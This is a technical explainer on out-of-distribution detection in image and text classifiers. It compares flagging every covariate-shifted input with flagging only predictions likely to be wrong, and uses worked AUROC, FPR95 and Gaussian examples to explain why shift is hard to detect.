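# Out-of-distribution detection under covariate shift: flagging every shifted input or only the predictions that cannot be trusted

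## What are covariate shift and out-of-distribution detection?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that do not come from the same distribution as its training data. Suppose a program, called a classifier, has learned from several thousand ordinary photographs to sort animals into cats, dogs and horses. It returns one of these three answers for any image. Now suppose it receives four images. The first is a clean photograph of a dog, much like the training photographs, and the classifier answers "dog". The second is a slightly out-of-focus photograph of a dog, and it still answers "dog". The third is a pencil sketch of a dog, which it labels "cat". The fourth is a photograph of a fox, for which any answer will be wrong because the training labels do not include foxes.

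Only the clean photograph is in-distribution (ID), meaning it comes from the same distribution as the training data. The blurred photograph and the sketch look different from the training images, but each still has a correct answer among the three labels, while the fox does not. Most research on OOD detection has focused on inputs like the fox, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). Researchers disagree on whether a detector should also flag the blurred dog.

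### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The joint distribution of training inputs x and their correct labels y, P(x, y), is the product of P(x), which describes how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same. A "covariate" here is any input feature, as Neuromatch's online course explains, though statisticians often use the word more narrowly.

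Storkey (2008), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, traces the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira and illustrates it with smoking. Let x be a person's recent smoking habits and y whether that person has lung cancer five years later. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, shifting P(x), but P(y|x), the risk for someone with given habits, stays the same. A model that has learned P(y|x) correctly can keep making the same predictions.

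Blurred photographs and sketches fit this definition less well. Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for a change in how something is measured, for instance under different lighting. The underlying scene x₀ keeps its relation to the label, but the map f that produces the recorded image x = f(x₀) has changed, so P(y|x) can change too. If a classifier tells ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour and a new camera adds a red cast, pixels that used to come from a ripe tomato now come from an unripe one, and the old P(y|x) is wrong.

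Image researchers mostly ignore this distinction. Wong's university lecture notes, *Distribution shift* (2022), count the change from real photographs to clipart or paintings as covariate shift. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applies the term to changes in weather, illumination or sensor noise, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, apply it to any change that preserves the label, such as going from handwritten to typed characters. This is reasonable for everyday objects, because the image nearly always determines the label. A drawing of a dog is still labelled "dog", and so is a blurred photograph of one. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that the covariate shift assumption holds whenever the label is deterministic. In image research, the term has therefore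 come to cover any change of style, quality or recording conditions that keeps the label, and a shifted input is an input of a known class that has undergone such a change.

The loose usage has drawbacks. The classical remedy for covariate shift is to retrain with weights, counting each training example more heavily if inputs like it are more common in use than they were in training. Dive into Deep Learning warns that this works only if every input met in use had some chance of appearing in the training data. Otherwise the required weight is infinite. A training set made up entirely of photographs contains no sketches to weight, so calling sketches "covariate shift" does not make this remedy work for them. Blur can also be so severe that nobody could tell the dog from the cat, and the change then no longer preserves the label in any useful sense.

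Shifts also vary in size. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) call a shift near when the new inputs differ only slightly from the training inputs and far when they differ a lot. They note that these terms describe how difficult a shift is, not a measured distance.

Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes absent from training, as the fox did. Formal definitions differ. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, requires that the training and test sets share no labels. Gabetni and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(y), and Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in P(y|x). All three definitions are meant to cover cases like the fox, but taken literally, a change in P(y) also covers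 a week in which the classifier sees twice as many horses as usual, even though horses are not a new class. Detection is concerned with whether the correct label is among those the classifier can assign.

### From logits to a detector score

A neural-network classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. Suppose the clean photograph of the dog gets logits of 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for horse. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For dog that gives e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 54.6 / 64.7, or about 0.84. Cat gets 0.11 and horse 0.04. The exponential makes the probabilities sensitive to changes in the logits. For example, raising the dog logit from 4 to 5 increases its probability to 0.94.

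Softmax probabilities always add up to one, and the classifier has no "none of these" option, so it must divide the full probability for the fox photograph among cat, dog and horse. The split can be uneven. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs.

An OOD detector adds two steps. It computes a detector score for each input, higher when the input looks more in-distribution, and compares the score with a threshold. *Igeood* (2022), which proposes its own detector, describes the standard baseline as flagging an input if its score is at or below the threshold and accepting it otherwise. The baseline's score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability. The MSP is 0.84 for the clean dog, and with three classes it cannot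 fall below one third.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using MSP to predict whether a classifier has made an error on an input and whether the input comes from a different distribution. They stated these as separate problems but used the same score for both, because correctly classified examples tend to have a higher MSP than either errors or out-of-distribution inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

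They also acknowledged that MSP is a poor measure of confidence if read as a literal probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%. MSP still separated the noise from real digits fairly well, because real digits usually scored even higher. A detector needs scores that rank inputs usefully, even though the values themselves can be badly off. Nine years later, Li and colleagues, who criticize the method, still described simple scores of this kind as highly competitive.

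MSP is a confidence-based detector because it uses only the classifier's outputs. Feature-based detectors score the network's internal representation of the input, for example by its distance from the nearest class of training examples.

### AUROC and FPR95 on ten images

Accuracy is a bad way to grade a detector because, if 99 inputs in 100 are clean, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but flags no shifted inputs. The two usual measures avoid this problem by treating clean and shifted inputs separately. Here are ten images, five clean and five shifted, with invented MSP scores.

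| Image | Origin | MSP | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | clean | 0.99 | right |
| Cat | clean | 0.97 | right |
| Dog, slightly blurred | shifted | 0.96 | right |
| Small pony, labelled "dog" | clean | 0.94 | wrong |
| Horse in fog | shifted | 0.90 | right |
| Horse | clean | 0.88 | right |
| Sketch of a dog | shifted | 0.75 | wrong |
| Cat, badly blurred | shifted | 0.62 | wrong |
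| Dog with a cat beside it | clean | 0.58 | right |
| Sketch of a horse | shifted | 0.45 | wrong |

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of clean inputs that the detector accepts against the share of shifted inputs that it accepts, as the threshold falls. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the area is the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be accepted scores higher than a randomly chosen input that should be flagged. With five images on each side, there are 25 pairs. The clean images at 0.99 and 0.97 each outscore all five shifted ones. The pony outscores four, the clean horse three, and the dog with the cat beside it one. That makes 18 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 72%. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%.

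FPR95 uses a single threshold instead of averaging over all thresholds. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs, and FPR95 is the share of shifted inputs that it also accepts, so lower is better. With five clean images, the detector cannot accept exactly 95%, so it has to accept all five, which lowers the threshold to just under 0.58. Four of the five shifted images score above that, so FPR95 is 80%.

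The term "false positive rate" in FPR95 can confuse newcomers, because in medicine or security a false positive is a false alarm. The usual convention in OOD detection, which Yang and colleagues set out, counts normal inputs as the positives, so a false positive is a shifted input that the detector wrongly accepts, or a missed alarm. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, because reversing both the scores and the roles doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly. But it does affect FPR95. If the detector must flag all five shifted images and we count the clean ones it flags by mistake, the same ten scores give 60% instead of 80%.

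A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%. If the score is unrelated to the shift, clean and shifted inputs have the same distribution of scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of one group also accepts 95% of the other. An FPR95 of 90% is therefore barely better than chance, and 97% is worse.

FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring clean inputs. Removing the picture of the dog with the cat lets the threshold rise to just under 0.88, which halves FPR95 to 40%. AUROC changes less, rising from 72% to 85%. In a test set of thousands, no single image affects FPR95 this much, but a group of hard clean images has the same effect if it makes up more than 5% of the set.

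Neither measure accounts for how rare shifted inputs are in practice. Suppose a strong detector with an FPR95 of 10% is run on 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are shifted. It catches 90 of the shifted inputs but also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean ones, which is 495, so only about 15% of the inputs it flags are shifted. For a similar reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

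Their results show that AUROC can vary widely with the kind of shift. With a classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, MSP separated test photographs from pictures of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%. They also tested a program that labels each word's part of speech, trained on newspaper text and run on weblogs. A noun in a weblog is still a noun, so this shift is almost purely one of style. MSP separated the weblogs from newspaper text with an AUROC of 61%, and its average on the weblog words was 93%. They noted that the weblogs were unusually close to the training text.

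### Shifted, wrong and unconfident

Being unusual, being misclassified and receiving a low-confidence prediction are separate properties of an input, though they are easy to confuse. The table includes an image with each property alone.

The slightly blurred photograph of a dog is shifted, but the classifier still labels it correctly. Its MSP is 0.96, which is higher than that of some of the clean photographs.

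The pony photograph is an ordinary image from the training distribution, but the classifier confidently mislabels it. Such cases are common enough in real data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that their classifiers' wrong answers on unshifted test images had an average MSP of 80% for small colour photographs and 86% for handwritten digits.

The photograph of the dog with a cat beside it is clean, and the classifier's answer matches the label. Its confidence is low only because "cat" would also have been a fair answer, so the probability splits between the two. Li and colleagues studied this case in ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, many of which show objects from several classes. Classifiers were markedly less certain about those photographs than about the rest, although both kinds came from the training distribution. Confidence-based scores reached an AUROC of only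 around 60% at telling the multi-object photographs from images of entirely new classes. Li and colleagues say that such scores mix label uncertainty, doubt about which known class is correct, with OOD uncertainty, doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution at all.

The properties also differ in what information is needed to check them. Checking whether the classifier is wrong about an input requires the correct label, which is normally missing while the classifier is in use. Checking whether the input is shifted requires knowing where it came from, which may not be clear from the image alone, since the training set probably contains a few soft-focus photographs too. Of the three properties, the classifier computes only confidence. A detector based on MSP has to infer shift or error from confidence, and the same scores can be better for detecting one than the other.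 In the ten-image example, right answers score higher than wrong ones in 19 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is 79%, compared with 72% for detecting shift.

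## Which shifted inputs should a detector flag?

In the ten-image example, the same MSP scores were better at detecting errors than at detecting shift, because a classifier can label a shifted image correctly and misclassify a clean one. Evaluating a detector therefore requires deciding which inputs it should flag, and researchers have proposed at least five answers. A dash in the table means that the goal doesn't specify whether to flag those inputs.

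| Input | Conventional detection | Full-spectrum detection | Covariate shift detection | Selective classification with new classes | Model-specific detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and right | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Clean and wrong | accept | accept | accept | flag | flag |
| Shifted and right | – | accept | flag | – | accept |
| Shifted and wrong | – | accept | flag | – | flag |
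| New class | flag | flag | flag | flag | flag |

In conventional detection, the detector must accept clean inputs and flag new classes, and the test set contains no shifted inputs of known classes. Researchers who mention shifted inputs often say the detector should accept them. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector that combines several classifiers, counts shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to classify them.

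*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) applies that view in its evaluation. It adds shifted images of known classes to the test set and counts it as a mistake when a detector flags one.

Covariate shift detection flags every shifted input, whether or not the prediction can be trusted. *Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) assigns every input a variable d, which is "in" if the input comes from the training distribution and "out" if it comes from any other. The detector's score should rise with the probability that d is "in". For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs but not foxes, a sketch of a dog and a photograph of a fox both count as "out".

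Selective classification originally meant letting a classifier abstain on ordinary inputs that it was likely to get wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, study the case where some inputs also come from new classes. They argue that OOD detection is useful because acting on a bad prediction is harmful, whether the input comes from a new class or is an ordinary one that the classifier got wrong. They define OOD inputs as those from new classes, so their goal doesn't cover shifted inputs from known classes, such as sketches of dogs. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, extend the same reasoning to shifted inputs and call the result model-specific detection.

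On the ten images, a perfect covariate shift detector flags the five shifted ones. A perfect model-specific detector flags four: the pony, the two sketches and the badly blurred cat. These two detectors differ on the pony, the slightly blurred dog and the horse in fog. A perfect full-spectrum detector flags nothing, because all ten images show known classes.

The choice of goal can also change which detector looks best. Xia and Bouganis compared MSP with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. Their classifier was trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and photographs from the nature collection iNaturalist served as new classes. Energy was better at conventional detection, but only because it gave the classifier's mistakes on clean images scores closer to those of its correct answers. It was no better than MSP at separating new classes from correct answers,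 and it was worse when the detector also had to reject the mistakes.

Xia and Bouganis also let the user set the penalties. Accepting a correct prediction has a penalty of 0, accepting a mistake on a clean input has a penalty of β, and accepting a new class has a penalty of 1 − β, where β is between 0 and 1. They grade a detector by the average penalty of the predictions it accepts. Suppose detector A accepts 100 predictions, including 6 clean mistakes and 4 foxes, while detector B accepts 100 with 2 clean mistakes and 8 foxes. At β = 0.5, both have an average penalty of 0.05. At β = 0.2, where the penalty for a fox is four times that for a mistake, A is better, with an average of 0.044 against B's 0.068, but at β = 0.8 B is better.

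### A label that depends on the classifier

Averly and Chao's definition is short. Let f be the classifier, S the set of classes it knows and U the set of new classes. Each test input x has a correct label y in either S or U. The input then gets a second label, z:

- z = +1 if f(x) = y, meaning that the detector should accept the input;
- z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y, meaning that the detector should flag it.

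The detector computes a score g(x, f) and predicts z = +1 when the score is above a threshold τ. For the slightly blurred dog, f(x) and y are both "dog", so z = +1. The sketch of a dog that the classifier calls "cat" gets −1, and so does the pony. The fox gets −1 with any classifier, because its label is in U and f can only return labels in S. Comparing f(x) with y covers new classes, shifted inputs and ordinary mistakes without requiring anyone to know where an input came from.

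The definition also changes how Averly and Chao set the threshold. The usual FPR95 threshold accepts 95% of all clean inputs, but theirs accepts 95% of the clean inputs that the classifier gets right, since rejecting a misclassified input does no harm. Misclassified inputs tend to score low, so leaving them out of the calculation usually allows a higher threshold, which also rejects more inputs from new classes.

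In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) had already proposed essentially the same goal, which they called out-of-model-scope detection. They define a model's scope as the inputs it labels correctly, and their ideal monitor flags every input outside that scope. Both proposals are versions of failure detection.

Averly and Chao argue that the all-or-nothing goals are special cases of their own goal, model-specific detection. If a classifier got every clean input of a known class right and every shifted one wrong, model-specific detection would flag the same inputs as covariate shift detection. If it got every input of a known class right, clean or shifted, model-specific detection would flag the same inputs as full-spectrum detection. Neither classifier is plausible. In Averly and Chao's tests, a standard ImageNet classifier correctly labelled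 24% of sketches, one type of shifted input.

The derivation correctly shows that the verdicts would match for a hypothetical classifier, but it doesn't show that people who want to flag every shifted input believe they have such a classifier. Averly and Chao start from the premise that a central purpose of detection is to stop wrong answers. Someone who wants a detector for another purpose can accept every step of the derivation and still prefer flagging every shifted input.

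### Should a detector ever flag a correct answer?

Yang, Zhou and Liu argue that flagging shifted inputs from known classes, or leaving them out of the test, contradicts the primary goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training distribution. One of their benchmarks imitates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training images come from an image bank in the Valencia region of Spain, and the shifted ones come from other sources, including a hospital in Hannover. If the goal were to detect covariate shift, a detector would be right to flag every X-ray from Hannover, but this would make the system useless to the hospital. Li and colleagues add that such shifts are the norm in practice. For example, speech recognisers encounter new accents, and driving systems encounter lane markings in new cities.

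This position also affects how researchers design detectors. Yang, Zhou and Liu's own score, SEM, starts from a log-probability that reflects both the content and the style of an image, then subtracts one that reflects mainly style. The more of style's influence this removes, the less the score can reveal about covariate shift.

Its weakness is that the detector accepts the sketch mislabelled "cat". A defender can reply that the classifier made that mistake and that better training would fix it. That is a reasonable aim for research, but a hospital has to use the classifier it has today. Averly and Chao argue that a robust model should generalise to shifted inputs and a weak one should reject them.

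Flagging every shifted input can waste correct answers, and Guérin and colleagues show how many. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in steps. The classifier got 94% of the original images right, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. If a system discards every flagged prediction, a perfect covariate shift detector applied to 100 images at factor 2 throws away 80 right answers to stop 20 wrong ones. At factor 4 it throws away 38 to stop 62, which is much easier to justify. The same detector accepts all the original images, including the six or so in every 100 that the classifier gets wrong. In the safety engineering terms Guérin and colleagues use, rejecting valid inputs reduces a system's availability, meaning its readiness to deliver a correct service, and accepting errors on familiar-looking inputs reduces its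 safety.

They also use the brightened images to argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. At factor 2, for example, the classifier still gets four in five images right, so it is unclear whether those images should count as out of distribution. They cite work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showing that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new data almost never lie between the training examples, so the model has to extrapolate even on ordinary test images. On this view, only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution, and anyone who builds a benchmark has to make a subjective choice about the rest.

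Failure detection avoids this problem unless an image is so damaged that nobody can name its class, in which case it is also unclear whether f(x) = y.

The waste argument applies only if flagging an answer means losing it. Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022), in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*, want detection for transparency. In their illustration, a system labels an image "horse" and separately reports that the image lies outside the training domain. No correct answer is lost, because the user sees both. They regard generalising to new domains and detecting them as complementary, so a better classifier doesn't make the detector redundant.

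The best argument for disclosure is that standard training offers performance guarantees only for inputs from the training distribution. Suppose a manufacturer advertises a classifier as 94% accurate based on tests with clean photographs. That figure doesn't apply to sketches, and the user needs to know this for every sketch, including those the classifier will get right, because nobody knows in advance which those are. But disclosure takes up the user's attention. If half the images in a clinic are slightly shifted, staff will soon stop reading the notices.

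In some applications, the goal is to detect the shift itself. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes an older task called sensory anomaly detection, which looks for differences in appearance between objects of the same kind and is used in industrial inspection and to recognize forged artworks. A forged portrait shows the right subject, so a classifier of subjects would label it correctly, but a buyer would still want it flagged.

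In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) respond to the full-spectrum view, focusing on medical images. Some shifts hide, distort or remove the visual evidence needed for a decision without changing the set of possible labels, and the classifier may still return a confident answer. Anthony and colleagues argue that generalising to such inputs is undesirable, and that the detector should flag them even when the answer happens to be right. In their tests on skin lesions, purple ink on the skin lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

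Model-specific detection also faces a serious objection, because it can treat lucky guesses as trustworthy. Suppose ink completely covers the lesion in 100 photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. A classifier that always answers "benign", with an MSP of 0.95, is right 50 times. Averly and Chao's rule gives z = +1 to those 50 and z = −1 to the other 50, although nothing visible distinguishes the two groups and a doctor should trust none of the answers. The problem is worst with few classes, since a classifier guessing evenly among ImageNet's thousand classes would be right by luck only about once in a thousand images.

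However, this argument applies only to shifts that damage the evidence. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from benign corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and the slightly blurred dog is at the benign end. Their argument is a good reason to flag some correct answers, but not to flag every shifted input.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) follows Guérin and colleagues in defining a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead counts an input as in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the features on which its final prediction stage relies. If those features are absent, the input is out of scope and the system should discard the prediction, even if it looks confident or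 happens to be correct. However, working out which internal features the network relies on is much harder than comparing a prediction with a label.

### Flagging only the uncertain predictions

A natural compromise is to flag an input only when the classifier's prediction is uncertain. Hsu and colleagues use similar language when they introduce their problem, asking how a model can avoid predicting on new classes and "reject a low confidence prediction" on a shifted input of a known class. But their variable d is "out" for every shifted input, so the detector should flag a sketch even if the classifier labels it with an MSP of 0.99. The two criteria flag the same shifted inputs only if the classifier has low confidence on all of them.

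Whether the compromise works depends on what "uncertain" means. If it means that the classifier's own confidence is low, for example that its MSP is below 0.8, then a detector that compares the MSP with 0.8 meets the goal perfectly. This is true for any classifier and any data, even if the confidence values are useless. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but raises the MSP of the first clean dog photograph from 0.84 to almost exactly 1. The MSP of most other inputs would also rise to near 1, so the detector would flag almost nothing and still meet the goal.

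A confidence threshold also misses confident errors. In the ten-image example, a threshold of 0.8 flags four images: the two sketches, the badly blurred cat and the dog with a cat beside it. That catches three of the four errors but misses the pony. To catch the pony, the detector has to flag seven of the ten images, including three that the classifier labelled correctly. Thresholding confidence can still be a sensible way to run a system, and selective classification usually does this. But it is a method, and judging whether it works requires a goal that doesn't refer to the classifier's confidence.

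If "uncertain" means that the answer is wrong, the goal is failure detection. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose detector thresholds, judges a detector by whether it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of where the inputs came from. The study notes that even the training set often contains inputs the detector should reject, because classifiers rarely get every training example right. Guérin and colleagues found that detectors improved when those examples were removed before the detectors were fitted.

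Under failure detection, the correct verdict on an input depends on the classifier. Guérin and colleagues point out that a network with a different architecture or different weights will probably have a different scope, and therefore a different ideal monitor. If a company retrains its animal classifier and the new version recognises the sketch of a dog that the old one got wrong, the detector should stop flagging the sketch. Researchers therefore have to recompute z for every classifier they test. If a detector gets an AUROC of 80% with one classifier and 85% with another, the scores come from different tests, and the second test may have been easier.

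Averly and Chao want the correct verdicts to depend on the classifier, because a detector should accept more inputs when the classifier is better. This dependence is less convenient for someone who needs to detect that a hospital has installed a new scanner. The scans come from the new scanner whichever classifier processes them, so the correct verdicts for covariate shift detection stay the same when the classifier is updated.

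Confidence alone isn't enough for the mixed goals either. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the optimal rule for selective classification when some inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). The rule is a linear combination of two numbers for each input. One is the classifier's expected loss if the input is in-distribution, which confidence can approximate. The other is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the input is under the OOD distribution and under the training distribution. A detector for this goal therefore still needs information about where the input came from. They also proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn a near-optimal rule from in-distribution examples alone, so their own method also learns from an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs.

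## Why can a shifted input be harder to find than a doubtful prediction?

A classifier computes its confidence in a prediction but nothing about where the input came from, so a detector of shifted inputs has less information to use than a detector of doubtful predictions. Detecting shifted inputs poses four difficulties, and a small calculation with hypothetical numbers can isolate each one.

### Correct answers dilute the signal

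AUROC for shift detection compares random pairs of one clean and one shifted input. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on shifted inputs. A random shifted input is one the classifier gets right with probability a and wrong with probability 1 − a, so the AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC(all shifted) = a × AUROC(shifted and right) + (1 − a) × AUROC(shifted and wrong)

Each part compares all the clean inputs with one group of shifted inputs. The formula is exact and holds for any score. In the ten-image example, a is 0.4. The clean images score higher than the two correctly labelled shifted images in 5 of 10 pairs, and higher than the three mislabelled ones in 13 of 15. The total is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.87, or 72%, as before.

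Suppose two classifiers are tested on the same shifted images, and for both, a confidence-based detector has an AUROC of 0.55 on the images the classifier gets right and 0.90 on those it gets wrong. The overall AUROC is 0.83 for a classifier that gets 20% of the images right, but only 0.62 for a more robust one that gets 80% right. The shift is harder to detect with the more robust classifier because more of its predictions are correct, and the detector is barely better than chance at flagging those images.

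The same change barely worsens failure detection. The scores above separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90 when a is 0.2 and 0.89 when a is 0.8. These values are for equal numbers of clean and shifted inputs, a classifier that gets every clean input right, and scores that follow bell curves of equal width in each group.

The dilution depends on the gap between the two parts. A detector that reacts mainly to style might score 0.95 on both groups, in which case the classifier's accuracy would make no difference. Retraining the classifier also changes the two parts. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared one architecture, ResNet-50, and differed only in training. On average, detection improved with accuracy up to the 76% that the original training recipe achieves, then declined slightly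 as newer recipes raised accuracy further, with a rank correlation of only −0.08. Some of those recipes pull the network's features closer together and narrow the range of its largest logits, which makes it harder for a detector to tell inputs apart. The test inputs came mainly from new classes, which the classifier can never get right, so dilution cannot explain the decline.

### Changes that the classifier ignores

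A good classifier ignores whatever doesn't affect the label. Suppose an input has two independent features, x₁ and x₂, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For a photograph of an animal, x₁ might describe the shape of the ears and x₂ the brightness of the image. The label depends only on x₁, and the shift moves x₂ by d standard deviations.

A classifier that has correctly learned this task computes its logits from x₁ alone. The shift does not change the distribution of x₁, so the classifier's confidence has the same distribution on clean and shifted inputs. The AUROC of confidence for detecting the shift is therefore 0.5, whether d is 1, 3 or 100.

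A test that uses x₂ does much better. Its AUROC is the probability that a random shifted input has a larger x₂ than a random clean one. The shifted value minus the clean value has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so this probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The AUROC is 0.76 at d = 1 and about 0.98 at d = 3.

Confidence still works for failure detection in this example. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and predictions made with confidence c are correct with probability c. Confidence then separates correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, regardless of d.

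Li and colleagues conclude that using a real network's predictions to signal covariate shift is directly at odds with how people should design classifiers. Engineers choose architectures and train on altered copies of images to keep predictions the same under this kind of change. Convolutional networks, for instance, apply the same filters at every position, so moving a dog across the picture has little effect on the prediction.

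Real classifiers are never perfectly invariant, so a change in x₂ usually affects their logits a little, but it doesn't necessarily lower their confidence. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, in each of which every logit is a linear function of the input. If one feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Suppose the logits there are 2t and 1.5t, where t is the value of the growing feature. The MSP is 0.62 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 10, so the classifier becomes more confident as the input becomes more unusual. Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under mild conditions, the uncertainty of such a classifier settles at a fixed level, and that averaging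 several networks doesn't remove the problem. Their theorem concerns a feature that grows without limit, so it is more relevant to hospital records, which motivated their work, than to photographs, where pixel brightness has a maximum.

Invariance does not fully explain why detectors miss shifts, because they also miss some that reduce the classifier's accuracy. In tests by Anthony and colleagues with ink on photographs of skin lesions, a feature-based detector often missed black ink, which was much harder to detect than red, even though it lowered the classifier's accuracy by nine percentage points. Across all the ink colours, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and how well the detector found the ink was only 0.39, though with so few colours the exact figure means little.

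### One shifted feature among 512

The test on x₂ worked because its designer knew that x₂ would shift. A detector fitted only to clean data has to test every feature, and the features that haven't shifted add noise.

Suppose there are 512 independent features, as many as the last layer before the logits has in ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean inputs, and the detector's measure of strangeness is the squared distance from the mean, which is the sum of the 512 squared features. The square of one clean feature has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 512 and variance 1,024. Moving one feature by d adds d² to the mean and 4d² to the variance. The difference between the sums for a random shifted input and a random clean one therefore has mean d² and variance 4·512 + 4d². With this many terms the difference roughly follows a bell curve, which gives

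AUROC ≈ Φ(d² / √(4·512 + 4d²))

At d = 3 this is Φ(9/45.7), or 0.58, compared with 0.98 for the test on x₂ alone. It would reach 0.98 only if the feature shifted by about 10 standard deviations.

The shift is much easier to find if it affects many features. When several features move, d² in the formula becomes the sum of their squared movements, so moving each of the 512 features by a little less than half a standard deviation also gives 0.98. A slight change to every part of the image, such as one caused by a new camera, could therefore be easier to detect than a large change in one property.

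Even with a single feature, a shift is harder to detect when the detector's designer doesn't know its direction. In an example from Li and colleagues, clean values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and shifted values follow one centred on 2. Scoring values with a perfect model of the clean data, so that those further from 0 on either side count as stranger, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Counting larger values as stranger gives 0.92, but the designer couldn't choose that rule from the clean data alone.

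Experiments on trained networks show the same problem. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis detector, a common feature-based method, on new classes, using features from four ImageNet classifiers. The detector measures how far an input lies from the nearest class centre, in units of the training data's spread in each direction. When they kept only the directions that were most useful for the particular test set, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. They chose the number of directions by trying several and keeping the best, so the gain depends on knowing the test set in advance. The 32 directions that helped the detector find one collection of new classes made it worse at finding close-up textures and photographs of plants and animals.

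*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap for scanned documents and newsgroup posts. In one test, a text classifier was trained without posts from a group about Macintosh hardware. Every detector fitted without examples of those posts had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60, but a linear classifier trained with labelled examples reached 0.88. The network's internal signals contained the information, but without examples there was no way to tell which signals to use.

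Both experiments used new classes, but the calculation doesn't involve labels, so it applies equally to a sketch of a known class. The direction of a shift also matters, because the Mahalanobis detector gives less weight to directions in which clean inputs already vary a lot. Moving an input by 3 units adds 9 to the squared distance along a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.09 along one with a standard deviation of 10. In the ink experiments by Anthony and colleagues, which did involve covariate shift, the ink's colour tended to affect the high-variance directions. This may explain why the detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The gap shrank when Anthony and colleagues removed the five directions most sensitive to colour, but they needed examples of the artefacts to choose those directions.

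Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a general version of this limit. Even if no OOD input is identical to a clean one, no algorithm that learns from clean examples alone works for every possible pair of distributions. Any finite set of clean examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs, and the same new input can be clean under some of them and OOD under others. Detection becomes learnable under suitable assumptions, such as a minimum distance between clean and OOD inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have helpful properties like this.

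### Overlapping distributions

Examples of the shift don't help detect it if unshifted and shifted inputs look the same. Suppose 20% of the training photographs and 30% of the deployment photographs are blurred, and nothing else has changed. The distribution has shifted, but a blurred photograph could easily have come from the training set.

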